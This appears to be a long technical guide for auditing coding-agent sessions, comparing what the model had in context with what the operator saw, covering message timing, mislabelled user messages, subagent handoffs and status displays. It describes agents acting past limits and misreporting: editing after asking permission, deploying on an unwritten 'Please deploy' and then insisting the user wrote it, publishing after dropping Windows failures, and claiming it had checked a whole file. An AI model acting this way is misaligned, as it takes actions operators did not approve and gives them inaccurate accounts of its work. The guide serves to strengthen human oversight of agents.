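The table follows an invented session in which an operator asks a coding agent to speed up invoice exports in an accounting program. Each step is one model call. The investigator has chosen three facts: the operator's rule about dates, the contents of lines 801 to 1,400 of export.py, and a release time that a hook inserts.

| Step | New on the screen | New in the context | What the agent seems to have | What the agent has | What the model does |
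|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Speed up the invoice export" | Startup text and the request | None of the three | None of the three | Lists the files |
| 2 | File list; "Keep dates as day/month/year, the bank rejects anything else" | Both items | Date rule | Date rule | Reads export.py |
| 3 | "Read export.py" | Lines 1–800 of 1,400 | Date rule, lines 801–1,400 | Date rule | Runs the tests |
| 4 | "42 tests passed" | Test output; hook's note that the new code goes live at 18:00 | Date rule, lines 801–1,400 | Date rule, release time | Rewrites a slow database query |
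| 5 | The edit | Confirmation of the edit | Date rule, lines 801–1,400 | Date rule, release time | Runs a speed test |
| 6 | "Speed test finished" | Speed test results | Date rule, lines 801–1,400 | Date rule, release time | Reports progress and hands back control |
| 7 | "Conversation compacted"; "Carry on" | Summary in place of steps 1–6; "Carry on" | Date rule, lines 801–1,400 | None of the three | Reads export.py |
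| 8 | "Read export.py" | Lines 1–800 again | Date rule, lines 801–1,400 | None of the three | Searches for code that handles dates |
| 9 | "Searched export.py" | Three matching lines, all in the first 800 | Date rule, lines 801–1,400 | None of the three | Changes dates to year-month-day |
| 10 | The edit | Confirmation of the edit | Date rule, lines 801–1,400 | None of the three | Reports that it has checked all of export.py |

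The summary at step 7 reads: "Goal: faster invoice export. Slow query rewritten, all tests pass. Next: look for other slow code in export.py." It describes the work fairly but omits the date rule. At step 9 the model changes the date format so that the program can sort invoices faster. The agent no longer has the rule in its context at that point, but the operator can still see it further up the screen and will probably conclude that the agent disobeyed it. Repeating the rule more sternly would work until the next compaction, but adding it to the main instruction file would last longer.

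The display overstates the agent's knowledge of the date rule at four steps (7 to 10) and of the end of the file at eight (3 to 10). It understates the agent's knowledge at steps 4 to 6, when the operator doesn't know that the agent has the release time. If the agent had declined a risky improvement at step 5 because the code was about to go live, she might have thought it lazy. These counts don't measure harm, because the missing rule makes no difference at steps 7 and 8 but matters a great deal at step 9.

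Real summaries are often harder to judge. If this one had included the phrase "keep the export compatible with the bank", the agent would have had a reason to be careful but would not have known the format. The investigator should record the fact as partly present and copy out the wording. Ideally, a second person would also judge the summary without knowing what the agent did next, because an obvious mistake at step 9 makes it tempting to conclude that the rule was missing.

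### When the context record is missing

Operators of hosted agents, which run on the provider's servers, often can't capture the requests sent to the model, but they can ask the provider for them. If the provider doesn't supply them, operators can still use the event log to prove that some information was absent from a request, such as a message that reached the harness after the request was sent. The log is much weaker evidence that something was present, because anything the harness delivered earlier may have been cut or compacted since.

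A tester can sometimes confirm that text was in the agent's context by planting a random string. Before the session, she puts the string near the end of a long file. At the step she wants to check, she copies the session, turns off the agent's tools in the copy and asks for the string. If the agent answers correctly, the string was in the copy's context, since the model could hardly have guessed it. A wrong answer is only weak evidence that the string was missing, because models sometimes fail to retrieve text that is in their context. Copying or resuming a session may also change its context (Claude Code can now drop reasoning, for example), so the result may not hold for the original.

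Release notes and documentation describe how the harness normally behaves, which is useful for forming a hypothesis about a particular session but does not confirm it. Without a readable context record, an investigator should not conclude:

- that the agent ignored an instruction, since it may never have received it or may have lost it;
- that compaction made the agent forget an instruction, which is why Yue's explanation remains only plausible;
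- that the agent had a whole file because the log contains a successful read;
- that the agent was unaware of something because its visible reasoning doesn't mention it.

Even a complete set of requests leaves some of the agent's context unknown if part of the reasoning is encrypted or the provider shows only a summary of it. The investigator can then report what the readable part contained, but must mark the rest "unknown".

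## How to check the order and authorship of messages

A captured request shows whether a message was in the agent's context. To judge a disputed edit, a reviewer also needs to know when the message entered the context, and sometimes whether the operator wrote it. Chat windows are poor evidence for both, because they usually place a message at the point in the conversation where the operator typed it, and they may not show how much text the harness sends the model under the operator's name.

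### Queued, steering and interrupting messages

The effect of a message typed while the agent is working depends on how the harness delivers it. A queued message waits for the current turn to end and then starts a new turn. A steering message joins the current turn at the next model call. An interrupting message ends the current turn early, and the agent starts again with the message in its context.

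GitHub explains that in the Copilot development kit, if a turn ends before the harness can deliver a steering message, the harness moves the message to the front of the queue. A small correction then becomes a separate task, which the agent starts after finishing the work the operator wanted to correct.

GitHub advises developers to display this change, but its sample code would make that difficult. The sample stores when the operator sent each message but not when the agent received it, and it empties the list of pending messages only when the agent becomes idle. If a developer displayed that list, a steering message that reached the model ten seconds into a ten-minute turn would look undelivered for the rest of the turn.

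An ordinary message also has different effects in different products. The table below draws on OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*, Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, the documentation of Kimi CLI (another coding agent), Replit's *Message Queue* and a staff reply in *Cursor's queued message doesn't work well with Codex models* (2026).

| Product | Ordinary message sent while the agent works | Other ways to send |
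|---|---|---|
| Codex in the terminal | Enter adds it to the current turn | Tab holds it for the next turn |
| Claude Code | Enter "queues" it, but the model receives it in the same turn, once the running tool calls finish | Ctrl+Enter sends it without waiting; Esc interrupts the turn and sends whatever is queued |
| Kimi CLI | Enter holds it until the turn ends | Ctrl+S adds it to the current turn |
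| Cursor | The harness holds it until the turn ends | Cmd+Enter or Ctrl+Enter sends it at once |
| Replit | The harness holds it until the agent finishes its current work loop | Pause stops the agent and lets the operator send a message ahead of the queue |

An operator who moves from Codex to Kimi CLI and presses Enter out of habit will make a mode error, and her correction will wait until the agent has finished. The word "queue" is also unreliable, because a queued message in Claude Code behaves like a steering message. Queued shell commands there do wait for the end of the turn, so if she queues a command and then a message, the message may well arrive first. Replit processes queued messages automatically only while the operator has the project open in an editor connected to the agent, so if she queues a follow-up and closes her laptop, it may still be waiting when she returns.

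These rules change. An earlier version of GitHub's guide to its command-line Copilot described both steering and a separate queue, but GitHub now describes everything typed during a task as steering. Products also don't always follow their own rules. A user of Cursor 2.0.54 reported in *Queued messages interrupt agent* that queued messages cut in after tool calls, although he had chosen "Send after current message". A user of the Codex app described the opposite problem in *A practical Codex app Steer workflow*, with the "Steer" option waiting for the turn to end. The terminal version of Codex once had a similar fault, in which pressing Enter could put a steering message into the queue for later turns. Cunningham's *tui: align pending steers with core acceptance* corrected it.

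### A correction that arrives too late

Suppose an agent is repairing a login page, and its model returns one output with two tool calls, the first to run the tests, which takes 27 seconds, and the second to edit the configuration file. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, a typical harness runs every tool call in that output, adds any waiting steering messages to the context as user messages, and only then calls the model again.

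| Time | What happens | What appears on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:03 | The model requests the test run and the edit | "Running tests" |
| 10:02:05 | The operator sends a message, which the harness holds | "Leave the configuration alone" |
| 10:02:30 | The tests finish and the harness makes the edit | "Edited config.yaml" |
| 10:02:31 | The harness adds the message to the context and calls the model | Nothing new |
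| 10:02:36 | The model replies | "Understood, I won't touch the configuration." |

The model requested the edit two seconds before the operator typed anything, and it promised to follow her instruction in the first model call that included her message. But to someone reading the right-hand column from top to bottom, the agent seems to break a clear instruction and then promise to obey it, as if it were covering up.

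The delay may also change what her message means. She wrote it when the file was untouched, but the model receives it just after a successful edit, when "leave the configuration alone" could easily mean "don't undo that". The agent then leaves the unwanted edit in place, following a reasonable reading of her words. A harness could prevent this by attaching the time she sent the message. Until it does, an operator can write corrections that don't depend on timing, such as "Don't change config.yaml, and if you already have, change it back."

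She would have done better to interrupt the agent, and she had 25 seconds to do it. OpenClaw has a mode in which a new message aborts the current run, and Esc interrupts the turn in Claude Code. Ctrl+Enter in Claude Code is less certain to help. If the agent is running a shell command, the harness moves the command to the background and delivers the message within the same turn, but an edit already waiting behind that command might still go ahead. This is worth testing before relying on the shortcut.

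### Log fields that settle the order

The agent could have taken the operator's message into account only if the harness sent the first request containing it no later than the request that produced the edit. The times shown on the screen, when the message appeared and when the edit ran, are the wrong ones to compare. In the example, the harness first sent the message to the agent at 10:02:31 and sent the request that produced the edit at 10:02:03 at the latest, so the edit was not disobedience.

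The time of the model's output can't replace the time of the request as a way to check whether the model had seen the operator's message. An edit produced at 10:02:08, three seconds after the operator typed, might still come from a request sent at 10:02:01, which couldn't have included the message.

Anyone with the captured requests can find both times in them, and otherwise has to rely on the event log. OpenAI's *Codex App Server* lists the relevant events for Codex: "turn/steer" adds operator input to a running turn, while "item/started" and "item/completed" mark the beginning and end of each item, including messages and commands. Codex's terminal display shows a steering message as pending in the footer until the harness records it as a user message. That record is good evidence of delivery unless the message was left over when the task finished. Cunningham's change makes the harness record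 a leftover message at that point, possibly after the last model call, and the model receives it only if another request follows.

lin-guanguo's *Claude session file schema* lists a timestamp for every record in Claude Code's session files and a record type for queue operations. A tool call and its result are separate records, so their timestamps show when the model requested the call and when the harness returned the result. Pearce's *Reading a Claude Code session, line by line* also reports queue records in version 2.1.150, but notes that Anthropic doesn't publish a complete list of record types. A script that depends on these record types may stop working after an update.

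Three complications deserve a check:

- The message may never have arrived. Until version 2.1.205, Claude Code could silently lose a message sent during a turn if the turn ended at a preset limit on its length, according to Anthropic. If a reviewer finds no delivery time, that may be the answer.
- The display and the harness may disagree about which turn is running. *feat(app-server): turn/steer API*, a change to Codex, describes how a display could treat a message as steering after the turn had already finished, when the harness had in fact started a new turn with it. Turn identifiers reveal this where times alone may not.
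- The times may come from different clocks. A browser and a remote server can easily differ by a few seconds, which is enough to reverse the order in the example. Numbering the requests avoids the problem.

An agent that can edit files on the operator's computer might also be able to edit the log. The same release of Claude Code added a rule against tampering with session transcripts, but the rule applies only in auto mode, where the harness decides many permission questions without asking the operator.

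### A permission request with the edit attached

No delivery rule can help an operator whose agent asks a question and acts on it in the same output. The Antigravity user mentioned earlier reported such a case in *Agent EXECUTING TOOL CALLS within the same turn as permission requests*. A screenshot shows Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning with the words "Awaiting User Confirmation", followed immediately by an edit to a source file. When asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had "bundled" its explanation and its action, and that the system runs tool calls as soon as the model generates them.

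This explanation fits the agent loop, in which the harness returns control to the user only when an output contains no tool call. But the agent may have had no information about how its harness schedules tool calls, and a model can produce a fluent explanation with or without that information. The question and the edit may instead have come from two separate model calls, with an automatic message between them that the model took for a yes. The screen might look the same in both cases.

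The user gave the step number, 1693, so someone with access to the log could distinguish between the two explanations by checking whether the question and the edit belong to a single model response. If they do, the agent's account is right on the main point, and nobody could have answered the question in time. If they don't, the reviewer should look at what entered the context between them.

The user asked Google to stop the model's output whenever a tool call is waiting. As a narrower fix, the harness could block edits until the operator clicks a button, whatever the model has written. A harness that relied on detecting permission requests in the model's prose would miss some.

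### Text from a turn that has closed

Text can also arrive late from the agent's side. agent-shell, a program for working with coding agents inside the text editor Emacs, displays the agent's text in pieces as they arrive, and a final response from the agent's side closes the turn. *Drop stale session/update notifications that arrive after turn completion* (timvisher-dd, 2026) reports that hooks running in the background after a tool call could cause some pieces to arrive after that final response. agent-shell then displayed them as part of the next turn. An operator who had just sent a new prompt could mistake the end of the old answer for the start of a reply and think the model had already received the new prompt.

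The fix sets a flag when a turn closes and discards any further messages or reasoning until the operator sends another prompt. The operator therefore never sees the late text, rather than seeing it out of order. The fix also seems incomplete, because the next prompt clears the flag, and late text that arrives just afterwards would presumably still appear in the wrong turn.

Another user, ElleNajt, objected for a different reason. She had connected a second program to the same session, and agent-shell was discarding the agent's replies to messages sent from that program. She removed the change from her own copy, and the maintainer then added a function that users can override. Labelling each piece of text with its turn would probably satisfy everyone, because the display could then put late text in the right place and mark it as late.

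### Questions that stop waiting for an answer

An agent that asks the operator a question normally stops work until the operator replies. On 1 July 2026 Anthropic changed this in Claude Code 2.1.198. If the operator did nothing for 60 seconds, the harness returned a result to the model with the message that there had been no response and that the user might be away from the keyboard. Alders's *Claude Code: Anatomy of a Misfeature* (2026) reproduces the line "No response after 60s — continued without an answer" from one of his own sessions, followed by the agent's message that it would use its best judgement.

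The message displayed here was accurate, but it appeared only after the agent had moved on. Someone who read the question and stepped away had no reason to expect a deadline, particularly as the release notes hadn't mentioned one. Alders says most of his article is research that Claude carried out, but the central facts have better support. Anthropic states in the release notes for version 2.1.200, two days later, that questions no longer continue automatically by default and that operators can set a time limit. Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, wrote on the forum Hacker News that the original change was his and should have been optional and listed in the notes. Users had complained that questions were unexpectedly blocking long jobs.

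Thariq added that he hadn't originally meant the question tool as a safety gate, though some people used it as one. The operator may see a question about which colour to use and a question about whether to delete a database in the same kind of box, so she needs a separate permission rule for any action that must not happen without her approval.

It is also unclear what a timeout leaves in the record. In Alders's session, the model received a statement that nobody had answered. Classmethod's *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* reports that in the later, optional version, the harness instead adopts whichever option is selected when time runs out. If so, a log could contain a choice the operator never made, and a reviewer would have to check whether the record marks it as a timeout. Codex has a comparable feature. According to Mercer's *Codex Auto-Answers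 Questions* (2026), a question with an optional time limit can resolve itself after 60 seconds.

A fault in Cursor was worse because it attributed a response to the user that he had not given. DevinBaillie's *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay* (2026) describes agents receiving "Questions skipped by the user" when the user had skipped nothing. The question stayed on the screen, and in one case the agent moved on while he was typing his answer. He left eight test questions unanswered, and all eight came back as skipped, after delays ranging from 18 minutes to 3 hours 17 minutes.

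Cursor's staff confirmed that when an idle connection dropped, the harness treated the open question as having an empty answer, which it turned into that sentence. They later wrote that from version 3.10 the agent keeps waiting. A user of version 3.7.40 reported in *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior* that an earlier fix had not fully worked. Logs from before version 3.10 may therefore mark a question as "skipped" when nobody skipped it.

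### Text under the operator's name

Cursor's false skip is one example of a wider problem. Model providers label each message in the context with a role, such as "user" or "assistant", and a harness often has to fit other material into one of these. Claude Code records tool results under the role "user". sg4tech's *Claude user role is not human* found that 86.7 per cent of the "user" records in one project's history were not plausibly typed by a person. The share will vary with how many tools an agent uses, but a reviewer who searches "user" records for the operator's messages will mostly find machine-generated text. Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Glossary* identifies a more useful field, "origin.kind", which shows what triggered a record.

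A label showing who wrote a message matters most when the agent is waiting for an answer. For example, an agent may ask whether to delete some old backups, and a background command may finish before the operator replies. The harness then notifies the model in a message with the user's role, which the model may mistake for permission. In version 2.1.205 of Claude Code, Anthropic added a statement to these notifications that no human input has occurred, so that the agent doesn't act on invented approvals. Notices that a subagent has finished need the same care.

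In another case the mistake was in the harness's own code, so the model could not have prevented it by reading more carefully. Claude Code can receive automatic messages from scheduled tasks and, through webhooks, from other services. Anthropic found that the harness was treating these messages as keyboard input, and changed it so that they could no longer approve a pending action in auto mode.

A user can also accidentally send text that the system wrote. In *Raw xml pre-filled message after /loop*, a user of Cursor's command-line agent reported that an internal notification had appeared in his input box. If he had pressed Enter without noticing, he would have sent it, and the log would have correctly listed him as the sender.

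### Whether the harness or the model is at fault

In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, the programmer Gareth Dwyer (2026) recounts asking Claude Code in January 2026 to preview an article and list its five worst errors. The agent found five typos. The conversation then continued with a message that, by his account, Dwyer had not written: "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." The agent published the draft, and when Dwyer asked about this, it insisted that he had written the message.

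In *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), Dwyer suggests that the harness mislabels some of the model's internal reasoning as coming from the user, which would explain why the model is so sure of itself. He rejects the argument that he should have given the agent less access, because he thinks users learn which mistakes to expect from a model and this is a different kind of mistake. He is right about that, but he had turned off permission prompts for his agents, and a prompt before publishing would probably have stopped this mistake.

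The rival explanation is that the model loses track of who is speaking. A discussion in *Edward James Young's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, notes that markers separate one speaker's text from another's. Without them, a model receives only continuous text and may continue the user's side of the conversation. On this view, Claude misread or garbled the markers and wrote the operator's next line as if it were her turn.

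The model's confidence doesn't favour either explanation, because a model that had misread its own sentence as the operator's would deny writing it just as firmly. In a later update, Dwyer said readers had told him of similar cases with other interfaces and models, including ChatGPT's website, often when a conversation was near the maximum context length. Separate harnesses could share a design fault, but this pattern makes the model a more likely cause than he first thought.

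The harness and the model can both be at fault in one session. *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* (RYSH233, 2026) describes a Cursor user who found messages he had never sent, including "I choose B" in Chinese, which the agent had acted on. Cursor's staff confirmed two bugs. The harness was adding an instruction to continue an interrupted reply even when the reply was complete. The model was also writing the tags that normally surround a user's message, and because the harness didn't neutralise them, the result looked like real input. Together, the bugs caused a loop that used up part of the user's quota.

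An investigator can check a particular incident by reading the first request after the disputed sentence. If the sentence is a separate message with the user's role, the harness put it there, even if the model originally wrote the words. If it is part of the assistant's message, the harness labelled it correctly and the model misread it. Screenshots like Dwyer's can't show which happened, because the interface may use its own rules to decide whose name to display.

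A harness can guard against either fault by accepting approvals only through a click or keypress in a permission prompt. A message reading "Please deploy" then can't authorise a deployment, no matter who seems to have written it.

### A test with marked messages

Documentation and bug reports suggest what to look for. A tester can then measure a particular version's behaviour in an afternoon, except for one step that must run overnight.

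1. Set up a project containing nothing valuable, turn on the capture of requests, and record the screen with a clock that shows seconds.
2. Give the agent a task with slow steps, for example to run a command that waits for a minute, write a line to a file, and then run the command again.
3. Send short messages that each contain a different random code, such as "Note K7QX, no action needed". Send one while the model is writing, another while a command is running, another during the closing message and a last one after the turn has ended. Repeat this for each way of sending a message.
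4. For each code, note the time typed, the time displayed and the time delivered. The time delivered is the time of the first request that contains the code. If the display marks messages as waiting, note when the mark disappears.
5. Count the tool calls that ran while a message looked delivered but wasn't. In the login example the message appeared at 10:02:05 and the model received it at 10:02:31, so the display was 26 seconds ahead and one edit ran in the gap.
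6. Have the agent ask a question, leave it unanswered, and let a background command finish. Then search the later requests for anything under the user's role that the tester didn't type, and check whether the agent went ahead.
7. Leave another question open overnight.

A long delay isn't a display fault if the interface marks the message as waiting. Claude Code shows a message in gray until the model starts responding to it, so the message may stay gray briefly after the model has received it. This error is less harmful than marking a message as received too early, because the operator may press Esc unnecessarily but won't rely on a correction the model hasn't received.

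Some faults depend on timing, so a few successes prove little. If thirty messages all arrive when they should, the true failure rate could still be almost 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The overnight question matters for a similar reason, because only two of DevinBaillie's eight unanswered questions came back as skipped within the first hour.

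## How to check what is shown of subagents and background work

When an agent hands part of its task to a subagent, a reviewer has two contexts to check: the subagent's and that of the lead agent, which started it. According to Anthropic, a Claude Code subagent works in its own context and returns only a summary to the lead. The operator can open the subagent's transcript and read the rest, so she may know more about the subagent's work than the lead does. At other times, the lead has a result that the operator has never seen.

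### From a tool result to the operator's screen

Suppose an operator wants to release a program for Linux and Windows and asks the lead agent whether the tests pass. The lead starts a subagent to run them. All 212 tests pass on Linux, but three fail on Windows. The report of the failures can be lost at any of five steps before it reaches her.

1. The lead writes the subagent's task. In Claude Code, a subagent normally starts without the operator's conversation, so it knows her wishes only if the lead repeats them or the project's instruction files contain them. If she said that Windows matters most and the lead wrote "run the tests", the subagent has no reason to emphasise Windows. A fork, which is a subagent that inherits the whole conversation, avoids this loss.
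2. The test output enters the subagent's context. The harness may shorten it on the way in, and may compact the subagent's context before the subagent finishes.
3. The subagent writes its closing message. The lead receives this message without the tool results behind it, so anything the subagent leaves out stays behind.
4. The harness delivers the message. If the subagent runs in the background, the lead at first receives only a notice that it has started, and the closing message follows in a later turn. Claude Code also scans the message for text that imitates the harness's own notices. The scan may add a backslash or a warning line but doesn't remove anything.
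5. The lead tells the operator. A captured request from an earlier version of Claude Code includes the tool description that the lead works from, which states that a subagent's result "is not visible to the user" and tells the lead to send her a concise summary.

In this invented case the operator is curious and opens the subagent's transcript while the tests are running.

| Time | What happens | Lead has the Windows failures | Operator has them |
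|---|---|---|---|
| 10:10 | Three tests fail on Windows | No | No |
| 10:11 | The operator reads the test output in the subagent's transcript | No | Yes |
| 10:14 | The subagent finishes with "All 212 tests pass on Linux" | No | Yes |
| 10:15 | The lead receives this and writes "Tests pass, ready to release" | No | Yes |
| 10:16 | The operator replies "Fix what's left, then publish" | No | Yes |
| 10:17 | The lead finds nothing left to fix and publishes | No | Yes |

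The lead didn't know about the Windows failures when it published. Its mistake was dropping the words "on Linux" from the subagent's message. The operator will probably conclude that it made the more serious mistake of publishing despite knowing about the failures. She read them in the same window where she talks to the lead, so it is easy to assume that the lead had read them too. If she had written "Fix the three Windows failures, then publish", the lead would have learned about them from her message.

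The operator can also leave the lead uninformed, because messages she types while a subagent's transcript is open in Claude Code go to that subagent and not to the lead. According to Anthropic, the input box in this view has read "Message @name…" since version 2.1.251, which should help. But some commands typed there, such as the one that compacts the conversation, still act on the lead's conversation after a request for confirmation. Permission prompts name the background subagent that made the request, but if the operator chooses an answer that lasts for the rest of the session, it also applies to the lead.

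### What the lead agent believes the operator can see

Cursor tells its lead agent that the beginning of the subagent's result is "already visible to the user" and not to repeat it unless asked, which is nearly the opposite of Claude Code's instruction. A staff member quoted Cursor's instruction in reply to litecode in *Agent offers to run sub-agent but cant see results in 'user-visible summary'*.

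litecode had accepted the lead's offer to run a subagent that audits forms for compliance. The lead, running on Claude Opus 4.7, then wrote that the checklist had gone to a "user-visible summary which I can't see directly", and started to audit the files itself. litecode stopped it, not wanting to pay for the same audit twice.

The staff member replied that the lead should have been able to read the result, and guessed that the model had taken the instruction about the user's view too literally. That is plausible, but litecode also mentioned that the lead could use the results when he called the subagent directly with a slash command, so the result may not have been delivered in the failing case. Checking whether the lead's next request after the subagent finished contains the checklist would settle the question.

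Each instruction suits the display it was written for. If a developer later collapses subagents' results into one line but leaves Cursor's instruction unchanged, the lead agent will not mention results that the operator can no longer see.

### Results that never reach the lead

In March 2026, version 1.0.5 of GitHub's command-line Copilot stopped notifying the model when a background agent had finished. vbomfim (2026), in *v1.0.5 regression*, reports that the finished agent appeared in the task list, but the user had to tell the model it was done. The notice arrived in both tests on version 1.0.4 and in none of the three on 1.0.5. With so few tests, there is a one in ten chance that both successes would fall on the older version even if the version made no difference. But vbomfim kept the model and the rest of the setup the same, and version 1.0.5 had changed how background agents exchange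 messages, so the version is probably the cause.

A Cursor user had the same trouble in June. In *I think Cursor is having issues seeing results from Subagent reviews*, tee-em reports that the editor showed two subagents had finished their reviews while the lead agent kept waiting for them. tee-em opened each report and pasted it into the main chat.

*fix: queue fallback notification when parent notification delivery fails* (MoerAI, 2026), a proposed repair to an open-source add-on for coding agents, shows how this can happen. The add-on marked a task as completed before notifying the lead. If the notification failed, perhaps because of a timeout, the status was already correct and nothing prompted a second attempt. MoerAI proposed queuing the failed notice so that the lead would get it later.

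Sometimes the lead receives a message, but a wrong or empty one.

- In Cursor, a lead that had ordered a code review received an error blaming an interrupted connection, although the review had finished within seconds. Staff confirmed the fault in *Subagent (Bugbot) completes but result returns "connection was interrupted"* and added that starting the review again would fail in the same way. The findings were in the subagent's transcript on disk all along.
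- Claude Code can run teams, in which the lead supervises several other sessions. Before version 2.1.251, a teammate's final answer might not reach the lead, which instead received a notice that the teammate was "available". From this the lead could tell that the teammate was idle, but not what it had found.
- Anthropic also fixed a fault that turned errors into successes. A subagent that had hit a usage limit could report the error message as its result, and the lead would take the task as done.

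Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions* explains that a session may hold a message from another session until the operator approves it. Someone watching only the sending session could easily assume that the other agent has already read the message.

Background commands have the same weakness as subagents. A user of Google's Antigravity reported in *Bug: command_status permanently returns "RUNNING" for completed background commands* that he could see a command's output and a new prompt in the terminal, but every time the agent checked, the status was still "RUNNING".

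In most of these cases the operator's screen was right and the lead was uninformed. But displays can also be wrong, showing work as finished while it is still running. In Cursor, opening a running subagent and then going back could make the main chat show it as "Completed", so a reviewer could trigger the fault by checking on the subagent. Staff reproduced this after a report by Artemonim, in *Subagents false complete*, and recommended the subagent's own view as the more reliable source. In *Sound of "finished" its played when waiting for sub agent*, staff described a known problem where Cursor could play its completion sound while a subagent was still working.

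### Background work by default

On 1 July 2026 Claude Code began running subagents in the background by default, as Anthropic's *v2.1.198* records. The lead agent keeps working and receives a notice when a subagent finishes. In an interactive session it can't wait for a subagent unless the operator changes a setting. The lead may therefore end its turn while subagents are still running, so its closing message doesn't show that all the work is finished.

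Operators who follow a session from a phone or browser see less of this work. Version 2.1.251 gave them a live view of tool calls and results, but only for subagents that the lead agent waits for. They still saw only a status for background subagents, the kind people now use most.

The terminal also removes evidence quickly. When a background subagent succeeds, its row disappears at once, and for 30 seconds a line at the bottom points to the task list. A failed subagent keeps its row for 30 seconds. An operator who returns after two minutes may find an empty panel whether her subagents succeeded, failed or never started. On 6 November, Anthropic (2026) added an "Earlier in this session" entry to the task list, where she can reopen finished subagents.

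Subagents can start other subagents. Anthropic's *v2.1.172* introduced this in June with up to five levels, and the default limit is now three. The panel shows them as a tree and marks a row "(+4)" if it has four others beneath it. In an interactive session, only the top-level subagent's summary returns to the main conversation. A third-level subagent's finding therefore reaches the operator only if three closing messages and then the lead's message all include it. If each writer independently kept a given detail 90 per cent of the time, it would reach her about 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴). The 90 per cent is invented, but the loss adds up quickly at any realistic figure.

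Using fewer subagents avoids the problem, because a reviewer can more easily check a single context. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) describes comparisons at several businesses in which a single agent, given extra instructions as it needed them, often did better work than a group of subagents. Anthropic was interested in quality, cost and speed rather than ease of review, and it still recommends subagents for parallel work or for tasks that would overload one context.

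### Rows stuck on "Working"

A dashboard lists many agents at once, so the operator depends on a word or a line for each. Claude Code's dashboard, agent view, gives every background session a row, but Anthropic notes that the subagents and teammates within a session don't get their own. By default, the harness lets the lead run up to 20 subagents in a session, so one row marked "Working" could represent anywhere from one to 21 agents.

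The status itself has often been wrong. In June 2026, Anthropic fixed a bug that left a session on "Working" forever if the operator had moved it to the background when it had nothing left to do. Other sessions stayed on "Working" for up to 30 seconds after replying, and a subagent could remain "active" after someone stopped the subagent beneath it. Because of these bugs, operators waste time waiting for agents that have already finished.

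The errors fixed in version 2.1.205 could do more damage. According to Anthropic, an agent that needed the operator's input could be labeled "working" again if its turn contained no readable text, so she wouldn't know it was waiting for her. Agents that had resumed work could also keep the label "failed" or "completed".

Many of these faults probably occur because the display keeps its own copy of each agent's state and updates it as events arrive. If it misses an event, the copy stays wrong until a later event corrects it. Anthropic's remedy for a stale "Running" label in its web and mobile panels fits this explanation, since the harness now sends the state of every task whenever a task joins or leaves the list. Docker, whose agent tool shows a count of background tasks, warns that in remote sessions the count is based only on events received while the viewer is connected. An operator who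 connects late may see too low a number.

Correct labels can also be misread. The "Completed" group in agent view includes sessions that failed or that someone stopped. The time at the end of a row counts from the start of the session, so "2h" doesn't mean that the status is two hours old or that the agent has spent two hours on its current step. If a session is waiting for the operator, she can open a small panel that shows how long it has waited.

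### Counts that disagree

carrotRakko, whose complaint about tool counts came up earlier, gave the figures in *Task tool shows inflated tool_uses count during execution vs completion*. While a subagent was preparing a daily summary, the screen showed "+44 more tool uses". When it finished, the total was 24. Both can't be right if they count the same thing, and neither the screen nor the complaint reveals which is wrong. A reviewer can find out by counting the tool calls in the subagent's transcript.

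A progress view's list of agents can be wrong even when its counter is right. Version 2.1.198 of Claude Code fixed a view that dropped the earliest agents from its list while the counter beside it stayed correct. An operator who counted the rows would have missed those agents.

### Headlines written by a model

Agent view used to show the text of an agent's latest tool call. Since version 2.1.205 it has shown a coloured word for the state, such as "Needs input", and a headline written by a classifier. Anthropic's current documentation describes a small model that writes a new summary at the end of each turn and every few minutes during long turns. Between summaries, the harness can update the row from the agent's recent output, at most once every 15 seconds, without calling a model.

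A headline of this kind is another account of the work, not a measurement of it. The agent describes what it is doing, and a second model may then shorten the description. In the release example, the headline could well be "Tests pass on Linux", which would leave out the Windows failures just as the subagent did. The name of a command that the harness has run is harder to understand, but it does record something that happened.

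Headlines are still useful, because someone with fifteen sessions can't follow fifteen streams of shell commands, and a short sentence probably helps her choose which to open. But she should look at the actual question or change before approving anything. Agent view makes this fairly easy, because its panel shows the exact question a waiting agent has asked.

Headlines can also be out of date. A row that reads "Running the test suite" at 10:00 may still read that at 10:02, after the agent has started rewriting the tests. The delay can be longer for subagents. Since 4 November, a progress summary can wait up to five minutes for the subagent's pending response with some cloud providers or when telemetry is turned off.

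### The audit

A reviewer can use the logs to check a finished session, but needs a screen recording to know what the operator saw. In GitHub's Copilot development kit, for instance, the harness streams progress updates and some other events live but never saves them.

1. Record the rows, counts and labels before opening any subagent, because in some versions opening one changes its label.
2. Count the subagents that started. Each one leaves a tool call in the log of the agent that started it, so the reviewer has to search the subagents' logs as well as the lead's. Forks that the operator started herself need adding. Claude Code also keeps a transcript file for each subagent, by default for 30 days, which gives an independent total. A subagent that resumes keeps its identifier, so two runs may share a file.
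3. Compare this total with the number on the screen at the busiest moment and at the end. Every missing subagent needs an explanation, such as a row that disappeared on success or a dashboard that lists only sessions.
4. Put each subagent's closing message beside the text that the lead received, taken from the first of the lead's requests that contains it. They should match, apart from markings added by the harness. Record anything else as altered, replaced by an error, or missing.
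5. Follow a few important facts from the subagent's tool results to its closing message, the lead's context and the main chat, and note where each one drops out. The method is the one used earlier for a single agent, with a separate column for each context.
6. For each result, measure the time between the subagent's last output and the lead's first request containing the result. If the subagent finished at 10:14:05 and the lead received its message at 10:16:40, then for 155 seconds the screen could show a finished subagent whose findings the lead didn't have.
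7. Measure the age of each status. At a chosen moment, find the event that the label or headline describes and subtract its time from the time on the screen. Labels and headlines need separate figures, since the harness may update them at different rates. Claude Code can also print the state of every session for a script to read, which gives the reviewer something to compare with the recording.

The last two steps are easier in a test than in a real session. A tester can ask for a subagent that runs a one-minute command, writes a file and finishes, and note when the display shows each change. The tester can also cut the network connection just as the subagent finishes, because a harness that sends its completion notice only once will leave the lead agent waiting.

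Random codes, used earlier to time the operator's messages, can also check the handoff from the subagent to the lead. The tester puts two codes in a file that only the subagent will read, and tells the subagent to include one in its closing message and leave the other out. When the subagent has finished, she searches the lead's requests for both codes. Only the one from the closing message should appear. If she has opened the subagent's transcript, she has seen both codes and can judge how strongly the screen suggests that the lead has seen them too.

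## How to check what collapsed tool calls and hidden reasoning leave out

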